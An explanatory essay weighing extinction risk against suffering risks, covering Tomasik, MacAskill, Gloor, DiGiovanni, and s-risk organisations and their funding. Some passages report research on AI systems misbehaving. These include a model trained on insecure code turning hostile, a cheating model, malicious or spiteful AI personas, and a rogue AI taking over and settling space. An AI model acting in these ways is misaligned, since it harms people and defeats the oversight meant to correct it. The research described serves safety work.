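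Whether someone should accept this gamble depends partly on her attitude to risk. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that we may not be permitted to just choose the option with the greatest expected value, and that we should instead use a decision theory that can give extra weight to the worse outcomes. One such theory starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible gain, multiplied by the square of its probability. In the example, the worst outcome is −1 and the gain from reaching the best future is 5,001, with a probability of 1%. The value of survival is then −1 + 0.0001 × 5,001, or about −0.5, whereas its ordinary expected value is about 49. A classical utilitarian who accepted this theory would prefer extinction, even though she gives happiness and suffering equal weight. People who find that absurd could reject the theory of risk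 or doubt that one extraordinary future makes up for 99 bad ones.

### Tomasik and the aliens

Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. He leaves out happiness, so this is not an estimate of whether the future will be good. The 70% includes, for example, a future in which a galaxy has a trillion happy inhabitants but slightly more suffering than would otherwise have occurred. A classical utilitarian can therefore agree with him and still want to settle space.

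Tomasik thinks that almost any large expansion of computing would increase suffering. A main reason his figure is only 70% is that aliens might settle our region of space if we don't. If they would cause more suffering than we would, our survival could reduce the total.

He first supposes that settlement guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering, and settlement by aliens 1 unit. If the probability that aliens come in our place is P, leaving space to them causes P units in expectation. Humans should then go if P is above 0.5. But Tomasik points out that humane values might not guide settlement from Earth. Competition could distort them, or a rogue AI could replace us. He gives this a probability of 0.5 and assumes the result would be as bad as settlement by aliens. Settlement from Earth then causes

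0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

units of suffering in expectation, so it is better only if P is above 0.75. Tomasik thinks it is hard to be that confident that aliens would come. Some models of how civilisations spread, including one by Robin Hanson, do make it very likely, while other theories imply that intelligent life is extremely rare.

The threshold changes if a rogue AI is better or worse than the average alien civilisation. In another version of the calculation, Tomasik assumes that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to a rogue AI:

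| Suffering caused by a rogue AI | Expected suffering if Earth settles space | Expected suffering if aliens do | Chance of aliens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 5.25 | 5.5 | 95% |

If rogue AIs would cause a great deal of suffering, it hardly matters that humans are kinder than aliens, because most of the expected suffering comes from futures that neither humans nor aliens control.

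All these figures assume that humans would cause half as much suffering as aliens. Tomasik thinks we may be kinder because we are much more empathetic than most animals, and because our values will naturally look better to us than those of strangers. The second is a poor reason to expect less suffering. He also says that our simulations might contain more of what we count as suffering, because the simulated minds would resemble ours. If humans and aliens were equally bad, our expansion into space could at best make no difference to the amount of suffering, and only if aliens were certain to expand there otherwise. Aliens might also arrive much later and reach fewer galaxies, which would raise the threshold further.

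Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more confident that humans are preferable, since our considered values probably depend on human culture and the structure of human brains. They conclude that pessimists about the future should become considerably less opposed to human survival. If humans would be kinder than aliens, pessimists should become less opposed, but how much less depends on how likely aliens are to come. If that chance is 20%, a pessimist should prefer human settlement only if aliens would be more than five times as bad as we would.

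There might also be suffering elsewhere that our descendants could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that relieving it could outweigh the suffering that settlement would cause. They assume, among other things, that future agents will spend 40 times as much on goals we would share as on goals opposed to ours. If we lower this to ten times and keep their other assumptions, the conclusion reverses. Even ten may be too high if many well-meant projects increase suffering by creating more life.

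### Could our descendants decide later?

If we are so uncertain whether the future will be good, perhaps we should leave the decision to later generations, who may know more. If humanity survives, they could study consciousness, debate ethics for a thousand years, and then stay on Earth if settling space looks bad. Extinction would be irreversible. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value.

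The argument works only if our descendants would make a better choice than we would and could stick to it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that our descendants would need good values, a better understanding of what settling space would be like, and a willingness to give up a great deal of wealth for moral reasons. They would also have to stop any group from leaving, since one fleet of self-copying probes could start a settlement that nobody could call back. A civilisation that met all but one of these conditions might settle space anyway.

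A more serious problem is that the people who could make the choice well are those whose settlements would need it least. Suppose survival is equally likely to lead to a careful civilisation or a careless one:

- The careful civilisation's settlements would be worth either 8 or −2, with equal probability.
- The careless civilisation's settlements would be worth either 2 or −18, with equal probability.

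If both civilisations always settle space, the expected value is −2.5. The careful one would find out in advance if the result would be −2 and stay at home, which raises the expected value to −2. The expected value would rise by another 4.5 if the careless one stayed at home when the result would be −18, but it won't. The option to stay at home therefore adds only 0.5, and survival still looks bad.

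Brauner and Grosse-Holz get a similar result from their own model. When they assumed a 90% chance that the value of the future lay between −0.9 and 0.9, the option of not settling space added only 0.07. They conclude that option value is positive but fairly small.

Tomasik expects that if well-meaning people discovered a huge new source of computing power, most of them would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. He thinks people usually want to promote life, and that suffering-focused values are losing out to this impulse.

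We may also lose the option of deciding later. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) builds on the claim that actions today can have predictable and lasting effects on the far future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the first wave of space settlement will claim essentially all the resources we could ever reach, and that it could begin within years or decades if AI greatly speeds up industry. Our grandchildren might then be unable to change how the stars were divided. This weakens the case for survival as a way to postpone the decision, but makes it more important who decides at the start.

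### Falling short of the best

A future can also go wrong without being worse than nothing. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates the chance that we survive this century from the value of the future if we do. He thinks the chance of survival is above 80%, but that a future in which we survive will on average be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. Using 80% and 10%, removing all risk to survival would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making every future in which we survive as good as the best would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

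Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the low estimate by arguing that even a "common-sense utopia" could miss most of the value that was possible. In their example, a hundred billion people live freely and wonderfully well, nature is recovering, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. But this world might be billions of times smaller than it could have been, or its digital beings might live far less well than they could. It might also tolerate some suffering for the sake of people's freedom, which would be a grave mistake if suffering deserves very heavy weight.

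One proposed model treats the value of the future as the product of many factors, so a single low factor can ruin a future that does well on all the others. If nine factors are perfect and the tenth is 0.1, the product is 0.1. This explains why a wonderful future might be hard to reach. But a product of numbers between zero and one can never be negative, so the model can't represent a future that is worse than nothing. Letting one factor, such as the treatment of digital minds, fall to −1 would make the product negative, and success on other factors, such as the size of the civilisation, would then make the future worse.

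A future that a classical utilitarian values at 10% of the best could also be harmless or terrible to a negative-leaning utilitarian. Suppose the best future has 100 units of happiness and no suffering. One future has 10 units of happiness and no suffering, and another has 60 of happiness and 50 of suffering. A classical utilitarian values both at 10. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness (k = 3), the first is still worth 10, but the second is worth −90. We therefore can't infer the balance between happiness and suffering from MacAskill's estimate.

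MacAskill says in a footnote that, taking moral uncertainty into account, he would give bad things such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. But he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. This makes him roughly a moderate, optimistic negative-leaning utilitarian in practice.

### Can anyone forecast this?

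According to the same footnote, many people who work on s-risks have concluded that they are "clueless", meaning that they can't tell whether their work does more good than harm in the long run. This is a deeper problem than being unsure how a coin with known odds will land, because for the far future we may have no good reason to choose one set of odds over another.

History is a poor guide to whether the future will hold more happiness than suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that we are extrapolating from 100,000 years of human existence and 200 years of industry to perhaps 500 million years on Earth, and far longer in space. They think people in the past would probably have got such a forecast wrong. Someone in 1921 might have expected growing wealth and kindness to reduce the suffering that humans cause, and would not have foreseen the rise of factory farming.

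*The Future Might Not Be So Great*, an essay on the Sentience Institute's website, gives six arguments that humanity's expansion would be good and six that it would be bad, but these lists don't produce a numerical estimate. Several arguments form opposing pairs, such as historical progress and historical harms. Others could support either side, including the nature of digital minds and what would happen without us. The essay's main claim is that people who prioritize reducing extinction risk are assuming that the future has a highly positive expected value, and that they should move some of their resources elsewhere if they come to think it is lower.

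Suppose a reader thinks a ratio of happiness to suffering anywhere from 0.5 to 100 is defensible, and can't justify favouring any part of that range. Any average she took would depend on how she weighted the possibilities, and she has no basis for choosing those weights. If she is a classical utilitarian, she can't say whether survival is good or bad. The same is true if she counts suffering 10 times as heavily as happiness (k = 10). If she counts it 200 times as heavily (k = 200), survival would be bad across the whole range, unless humanity's absence would leave even more suffering behind.

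## What to do: reducing extinction risk or reducing suffering risk

Lukas Gloor sorts moral views by what they recommend in practice. For the far future, a downside-focused view puts preventing very bad outcomes ahead of creating very good ones, and an upside-focused view does the opposite. Which category a view falls into depends on facts as well as values. A classical utilitarian is upside-focused if vast happiness is easier to create than vast suffering is to prevent, but she would become downside-focused if she learned that the future was almost certain to be terrible.

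Gloor guesses that a view is clearly downside-focused if it makes preventing extreme suffering 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the greatest happiness. At lower ratios, he finds the priorities less clear. His estimate is no more reliable than his forecast of what can be achieved by reducing extinction risk and by reducing suffering risk.

Critics object that the label covers people who disagree about nearly everything. A strict negative utilitarian would prefer an empty universe to almost any inhabited one, while a moderate with k = 10 might want humanity to fill the galaxy. Gloor replies that views tend to fall into two groups on which far-future work to choose, even if they rank outcomes differently.

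### Pandemics and shelters

Gloor illustrates the downside-focused view with two possible futures. In one, life on Earth goes on as it does today, with one unit of suffering. In the other, settlers fill space with a billion units of suffering. Suppose each future has a 10% chance. Replacing the first with a paradise on Earth would reduce expected suffering by 0.1 units, while cutting the chance of the second from 10% to 9% would reduce it by 10 million.

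Upside-focused people reason the same way about the best futures, so they want above all to keep those futures possible. They have good reason to fund pandemic prevention and shelters where a few thousand people could survive a disaster and rebuild.

For downside-focused people, the value of preventing a large pandemic or nuclear war depends on what would happen afterwards. Gloor thinks such a disaster has roughly an 80 to 90% chance of only delaying the settlement of space, because the survivors would eventually recover. They might have worse values or more hostile governments than we do. Suppose settlement on our present course would cause 100 units of suffering, and settlement after a recovery, which has an 85% chance, would cause 120. The disaster then leads to an expected 0.85 × 120 = 102 units, so even someone who cares only about suffering should want to prevent it. If settlement after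 a recovery would cause 110 units, the disaster leads to an expected 93.5, so preventing it would increase expected suffering. Gloor leans towards the second conclusion but says the question is hard to assess.

Shelters look worse from this point of view, because they make recovery more likely without preventing the disaster. If they raise the chance of recovery from 85% to 90%, they add 0.05 × 120 = 6 units of suffering.

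These sums leave out the victims of the disaster and everyone who wants humanity to continue. Gloor thinks morality includes both altruism and duties to respect other people's goals, so someone whose altruism is only about suffering can still oppose extinction.

### Extinction caused by AI

A superintelligent AI that caused human extinction might survive and settle other star systems, creating cruel simulations and subroutines that suffer. A virus that killed everyone would leave those systems empty. Suppose settlement by humans would cause 20 units of suffering and settlement by a rogue AI would cause 30. For someone who counts only suffering, preventing extinction by a virus increases suffering by 20 units, while preventing an AI takeover reduces it by 10. But if the rogue AI would cause only 5 units, preventing the takeover increases suffering by 15.

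Upside-focused and downside-focused people can agree on AI alignment if a typical rogue AI would cause more suffering than humans would. Gloor expects compassionate goals to prevent most of the suffering that an indifferent AI would cause, though his main doubt is about near misses. He concludes that, from a downside-focused view, alignment work is neutral or slightly good if researchers ignore the worst failures, and very good if they take care to avoid them.

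DiGiovanni adds that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. An AI aligned with a sadist could cause vast suffering on his orders, and a misaligned AI might have no use for minds and so never create any that suffer.

### Safeguards in the AI itself

Some alignment work serves both groups. Gloor favours AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off, which gives people more time to notice flaws. He would also like developers to start with a system of limited influence that keeps the peace while people work out what they want. He especially favours policies that prevent an arms race between developers, because rushed projects are more likely to make the worst mistakes.

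The most concrete results so far come from experiments on language models. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, its researchers collaborated on the original emergent misalignment paper, in which training on insecure code made a model hostile in other conversations. They also led work on inoculation prompting, the technique that helped with Anthropic's cheating model. Trainers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model learns to do it on request and is less likely to adopt it as part of its character. The title of one of the Center's own 2026 publications, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, suggests caution in interpreting results from this technique.

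The Center studies these changes of character because it considers malicious AI personas an especially dangerous source of s-risks. In unpublished work, it has also tested whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in general. A spiteful AI would be worse than an indifferent one because it would want its rivals to suffer even when their suffering brought it no other benefit.

A fallback goal is a simpler goal for an AI to pursue if it fails to learn what people value, such as creating no new minds and shutting itself down. This would help only if the AI noticed its failure, since one that was confident in a distorted set of values would never use the fallback. If rivals know that an AI will try to minimise suffering as its fallback, they can threaten to create some. An AI that shuts down is harder to blackmail, but it can't protect anyone from a cruel rival. Fallback goals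 are still only a proposal, for AI systems that nobody has built yet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, proposes keeping AI designs far from any that could produce outcomes worse than death, so that many things would have to go wrong at once to cause such an outcome. If an AI contains a complete description of a good life, a single reversed sign is enough to cause one. If it can only design vaccines, the same mistake might produce a deadly disease, which would be terrible but would not cause astronomical suffering. Gloor agrees that early AI systems shouldn't try to capture human values in full.

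Such an AI can't build a paradise either. But by Bostrom's arithmetic, waiting ten years to build one loses about ten billionths of the future's value, so even an upside-focused person should accept the delay if it reduces the risk of disaster by slightly more than that. The more serious difficulty is that developers have taken a different approach. Language models learn from ordinary text a detailed picture of what people love and fear, before anyone decides how to use the models. Yudkowsky's principle would be hard to apply to them without removing much of what makes them useful.

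### Threats that hurt nobody

Another safeguard, meant for conflicts between AIs, is to give an AI a surrogate goal, which makes it care as much about preventing something harmless as about preventing suffering. The compassionate AI described earlier would lose 10 units of value by giving up a group of stars, and 40 if its rival carried out a threat to create suffering. It gives in if it thinks the threat has more than a one in four chance of being real. Its designers could make it also count the production of a certain kind of useless steel cube as a loss of 40 units. If the cubes take slightly fewer resources to make than suffering minds, its rival will threaten to make cubes instead. The compassionate AI gives in as often as before, but if the two misjudge each other and the threat is carried out, the rival will make steel cubes rather than suffering minds.

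The AI has to count the cubes as being as great a loss as the suffering they replace. If it counted them as a loss of only 5 units, it would never give up 10 to prevent them, and the rival would go back to threatening suffering. If it counted them as a loss of 100, it would give in whenever the threat seemed more than 10% likely to be real, which would invite more threats. The rival also has to believe that the AI cares about steel cubes, and it may be hard to convince.

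A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off than they would have been without it, however the bargaining turns out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) lists research on implementing surrogate goals and two papers on safe Pareto improvements by DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé. One is about when agents that can read each other's programs would choose such a change out of self-interest. This matters because a safe Pareto improvement is of little use if each side expects to gain by refusing it.

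Progress towards using the idea has been slower. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes a February workshop on what to ask of AI companies, where participants said the concepts needed more clarification. The Center published a new research agenda in April and has begun testing whether language models make rash commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later. For example, an AI that had promised never to negotiate over surrogates might be unable to take back that promise when it met a rival.

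### Changing values and restraining rulers

Some measures don't depend on AI design. If people cared more about animals and digital minds, they would be less likely to create miserable workers or take wildlife to other planets. DiGiovanni recommends promoting a norm against risking large-scale suffering, and says that broad measures like this can improve a wider range of futures than a technical fix. The welfare programmes at AI companies are a small sign of progress, but the number of animals on factory farms shows how much suffering people can tolerate. Wider concern could also backfire, because people who come to love digital minds may want to create far more of them.

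Another broad measure is to keep malevolent people, such as sadists and psychopaths, out of powerful positions. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann suggest developing hard-to-cheat tests for malevolent traits, which could help. But even a fairly accurate test would flag many harmless people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and the test identifies 90% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It would flag 9 malevolent candidates and 99 harmless ones. Whoever ran the test would also gain considerable power, and might be malevolent themselves.

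Limiting what any one person can do with AI, whatever their character, may be a more promising barrier. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse their orders, but obedient AI systems could replace them. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought plans further work with AI companies on safeguards against people using AI to seize power. Forethought doesn't present this as work on s-risks, and people can support it without giving suffering extra weight.

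### Compromise instead of sabotage

The leading writers on s-risks reject violence and sabotage, though someone who expects space settlement to cause vast suffering might be tempted to stop it by force. Most people would reject such acts simply because they wrong their victims, but someone who cares only about consequences also has good reasons to reject them.

Using force to prevent space settlement would probably fail. Gloor estimates that even a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation would usually only delay settlement, and it might leave crueller people in charge. A failed attempt would also discredit everyone else who worries about suffering.

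Compromise can prevent more suffering than trying to stop space settlement. Suppose settlement would cause 100 units of suffering, and its opponents have a 1% chance of stopping it. Trying to stop it reduces expected suffering by 1 unit. If they instead agree to let settlement go ahead in return for safeguards that reduce suffering by a fifth, they prevent 20 units. If the settlers value the future at 1,000 units, a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 10 units, so they also gain from the deal if the safeguards reduce that value by less than 10. Such a deal is possible because the two sides have different priorities. Settlers may hardly mind having to build workers that can't feel pain, while their opponents care about little besides preventing suffering.

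Tomasik compares the situation to an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose each gets 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, cheating always scores higher. But over ten rounds against a player who cooperates until she is cheated and then always cheats, steady cooperation earns 30 points, while cheating from the start earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. Similarly, people who sabotaged space settlement would lose the goodwill they need for every later negotiation.

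The comparison is weakest at the end of the game, when nobody can punish a cheater afterwards. A player who cooperates for nine rounds and cheats in the tenth gets 32 points. Settlers who have left with most of the resources might also be beyond punishment. Suffering reducers would therefore do well to get the safeguards built before the settlers leave, or to persuade the settlers to want them. Persuasion may be easier than it sounds, since hardly anyone likes suffering.

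If disagreements about values justified sabotage, disagreements about facts would too. Gloor imagines two altruists who both count suffering ten times as much as happiness, but one has become pessimistic about the future. If the pessimist were entitled to sabotage the other's work, altruists would have to guard against any colleague who might become more pessimistic.

Moral uncertainty is another reason for moderation. Suppose a donor thinks k might be 1 or 20, and is choosing between the two invented projects used earlier to test the astronomical waste argument. Reducing extinction risk was worth 0.09 at k = 1 and −0.1 at k = 20, while reducing future suffering was worth 0.08 at k = 1 and 1.6 at k = 20. The second project is almost as good as the first if k is 1 and far better if k is 20. She can see this without averaging the scores. Averaging would be a mistake if the two views have no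 common unit, because the view with the larger k tends to produce larger numbers.

Instead of averaging across moral views, someone unsure which is right can imagine a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to how likely she thinks it is, and the members bargain over what to do. They would probably vote for projects that several views support and avoid ones that are disastrous according to some views. DiGiovanni argues that reducing s-risks does well by this standard, because most moral views support preventing severe suffering but differ on which good things to create. This supports preventing suffering within a flourishing future much more than preventing the future itself, because most of the parliament would vote against the latter.

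The Center on Long-Term Risk takes a similar position on its *About us* page. The Center's main ethical concern is involuntary suffering, but it acts on this concern within "a framework of commonsensical value pluralism" and with a strong focus on cooperation.

### Is the work likely to help?

Whether the objection to tiny probabilities applies here depends on how much researchers can achieve. Suppose fifty researchers reduce the chance of an astronomical disaster from 1% to 0.99%. Together they have a one in 10,000 chance of preventing the disaster, or one in 500,000 each. Those are better odds than most voters have of deciding a national election. With such odds, the field wouldn't be relying on one in a trillion chances, but nobody can show that the real figures are anything like these. Gloor admits that he knows of no one who has assigned probabilities to the various s-risks in a principled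 way.

DiGiovanni concedes that if the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, people who expect the future to be very good have less reason to prioritize s-risks. Those who give suffering much more weight can put s-risks first even at a lower probability. So the two groups may choose different work even if they agree on every forecast.

DiGiovanni responds to the objection that we are clueless about long-run effects by arguing that some events could put the world into a state that lasts for a very long time. If the first AI able to defend its goals keeps them forever, a researcher who wants to influence the far future needs a much shorter forecast, covering only her effect on that AI. She still has to know which goals would lead to less suffering, and DiGiovanni accepts that this may be very hard. Another approach is to pass on knowledge and good institutions to later generations,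 who will understand the dangers better, but this works only if they also want to reduce suffering.

The field is small, so the best opportunities may still be available. Preventing the worst outcomes may also be easier than achieving a utopia. But DiGiovanni warns that a problem can look more neglected than it is. For instance, reducing political polarisation might make s-risks less likely, and many people already work on that for other reasons.

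The most worrying objection to work on suffering risks is that it could make things worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* says that many intuitive approaches backfire through unintended consequences, such as threats against compassionate AIs and near misses. Even promoting safe Pareto improvements might undermine them, for example if a badly designed surrogate goal made AIs distrust the idea.

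Suppose a measure has a 60% chance of reducing an s-risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of increasing it by a tenth. On average, the measure reduces the risk by 2%. If the harmful effect were twice as large, the measure would increase the risk by 2% on average. A small error about the size of a side effect can therefore turn a good project into a bad one. DiGiovanni suggests that narrowly targeted measures may be safer because they change fewer things at once. The Center has studied how to tell in advance whether a measure will help, and when to use it. According to its 2025 review, much of that research isn't public, so outsiders can't easily check whether the Center has solved the problem.

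### The organisations and their resources

Two small organisations concentrate on s-risks, the Center on Long-Term Risk in London and the Center for Reducing Suffering. The first began in 2013 with volunteers. Its *Transparency* page lists expenses of $28,422 for 2014. The Charity Commission's *Center on Long-term Risk* entry shows that the center spent £2.36 million in 2024, when its income was £2.31 million, down from £3.38 million in 2022.

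The Center's total spending in 2024 overstates its research effort, because almost £1 million went on rent, maintenance, end-of-lease repairs and depreciation. Much of that was connected with an office the Center gave up at the end of the year. According to its accounts, staff costs were about £857,000, and its fund for outside researchers made three grants totalling £128,874.

The organisation has also changed a lot since then. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Of his two successors, Mia Taylor left that August and Tristan Cook remains managing director. The Charity Commission lists 17 employees for 2024, while the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page now lists nine staff, six of them researchers, and four independent affiliates. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of staff, but the Center says departures reduced its work on building a research community.

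For 2026, the Center aimed to raise $400,000 to complete its budget and hire more researchers. It has since narrowed its experimental work to malevolent AI personas. Of its eight summer fellows in 2026, six are working on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on broader questions about s-risks. The Center says its "very limited capacity" is holding up research on safe Pareto improvements, so it also planned a four-week online course for August to train more people in the subject.

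The Center for Reducing Suffering is smaller and works more on ethics and public outreach. Its team grew from three people to seven in 2025. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) asks for $200,000, which would pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, and says all the center's money comes from individual donors. The center's plans for 2026 include an introductory fellowship on s-risks, new research and the publication of Magnus Vinding's book *Compassionate Purpose*.

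Larger organisations cover parts of the subject without specialising in it. Rethink Priorities, which researches digital minds along with global health, animal welfare and other topics, reports a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 in *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025). That is more than twelve times what the two s-risk organisations together aimed to raise for that year, though the Center on Long-Term Risk also had reserves and other funding.
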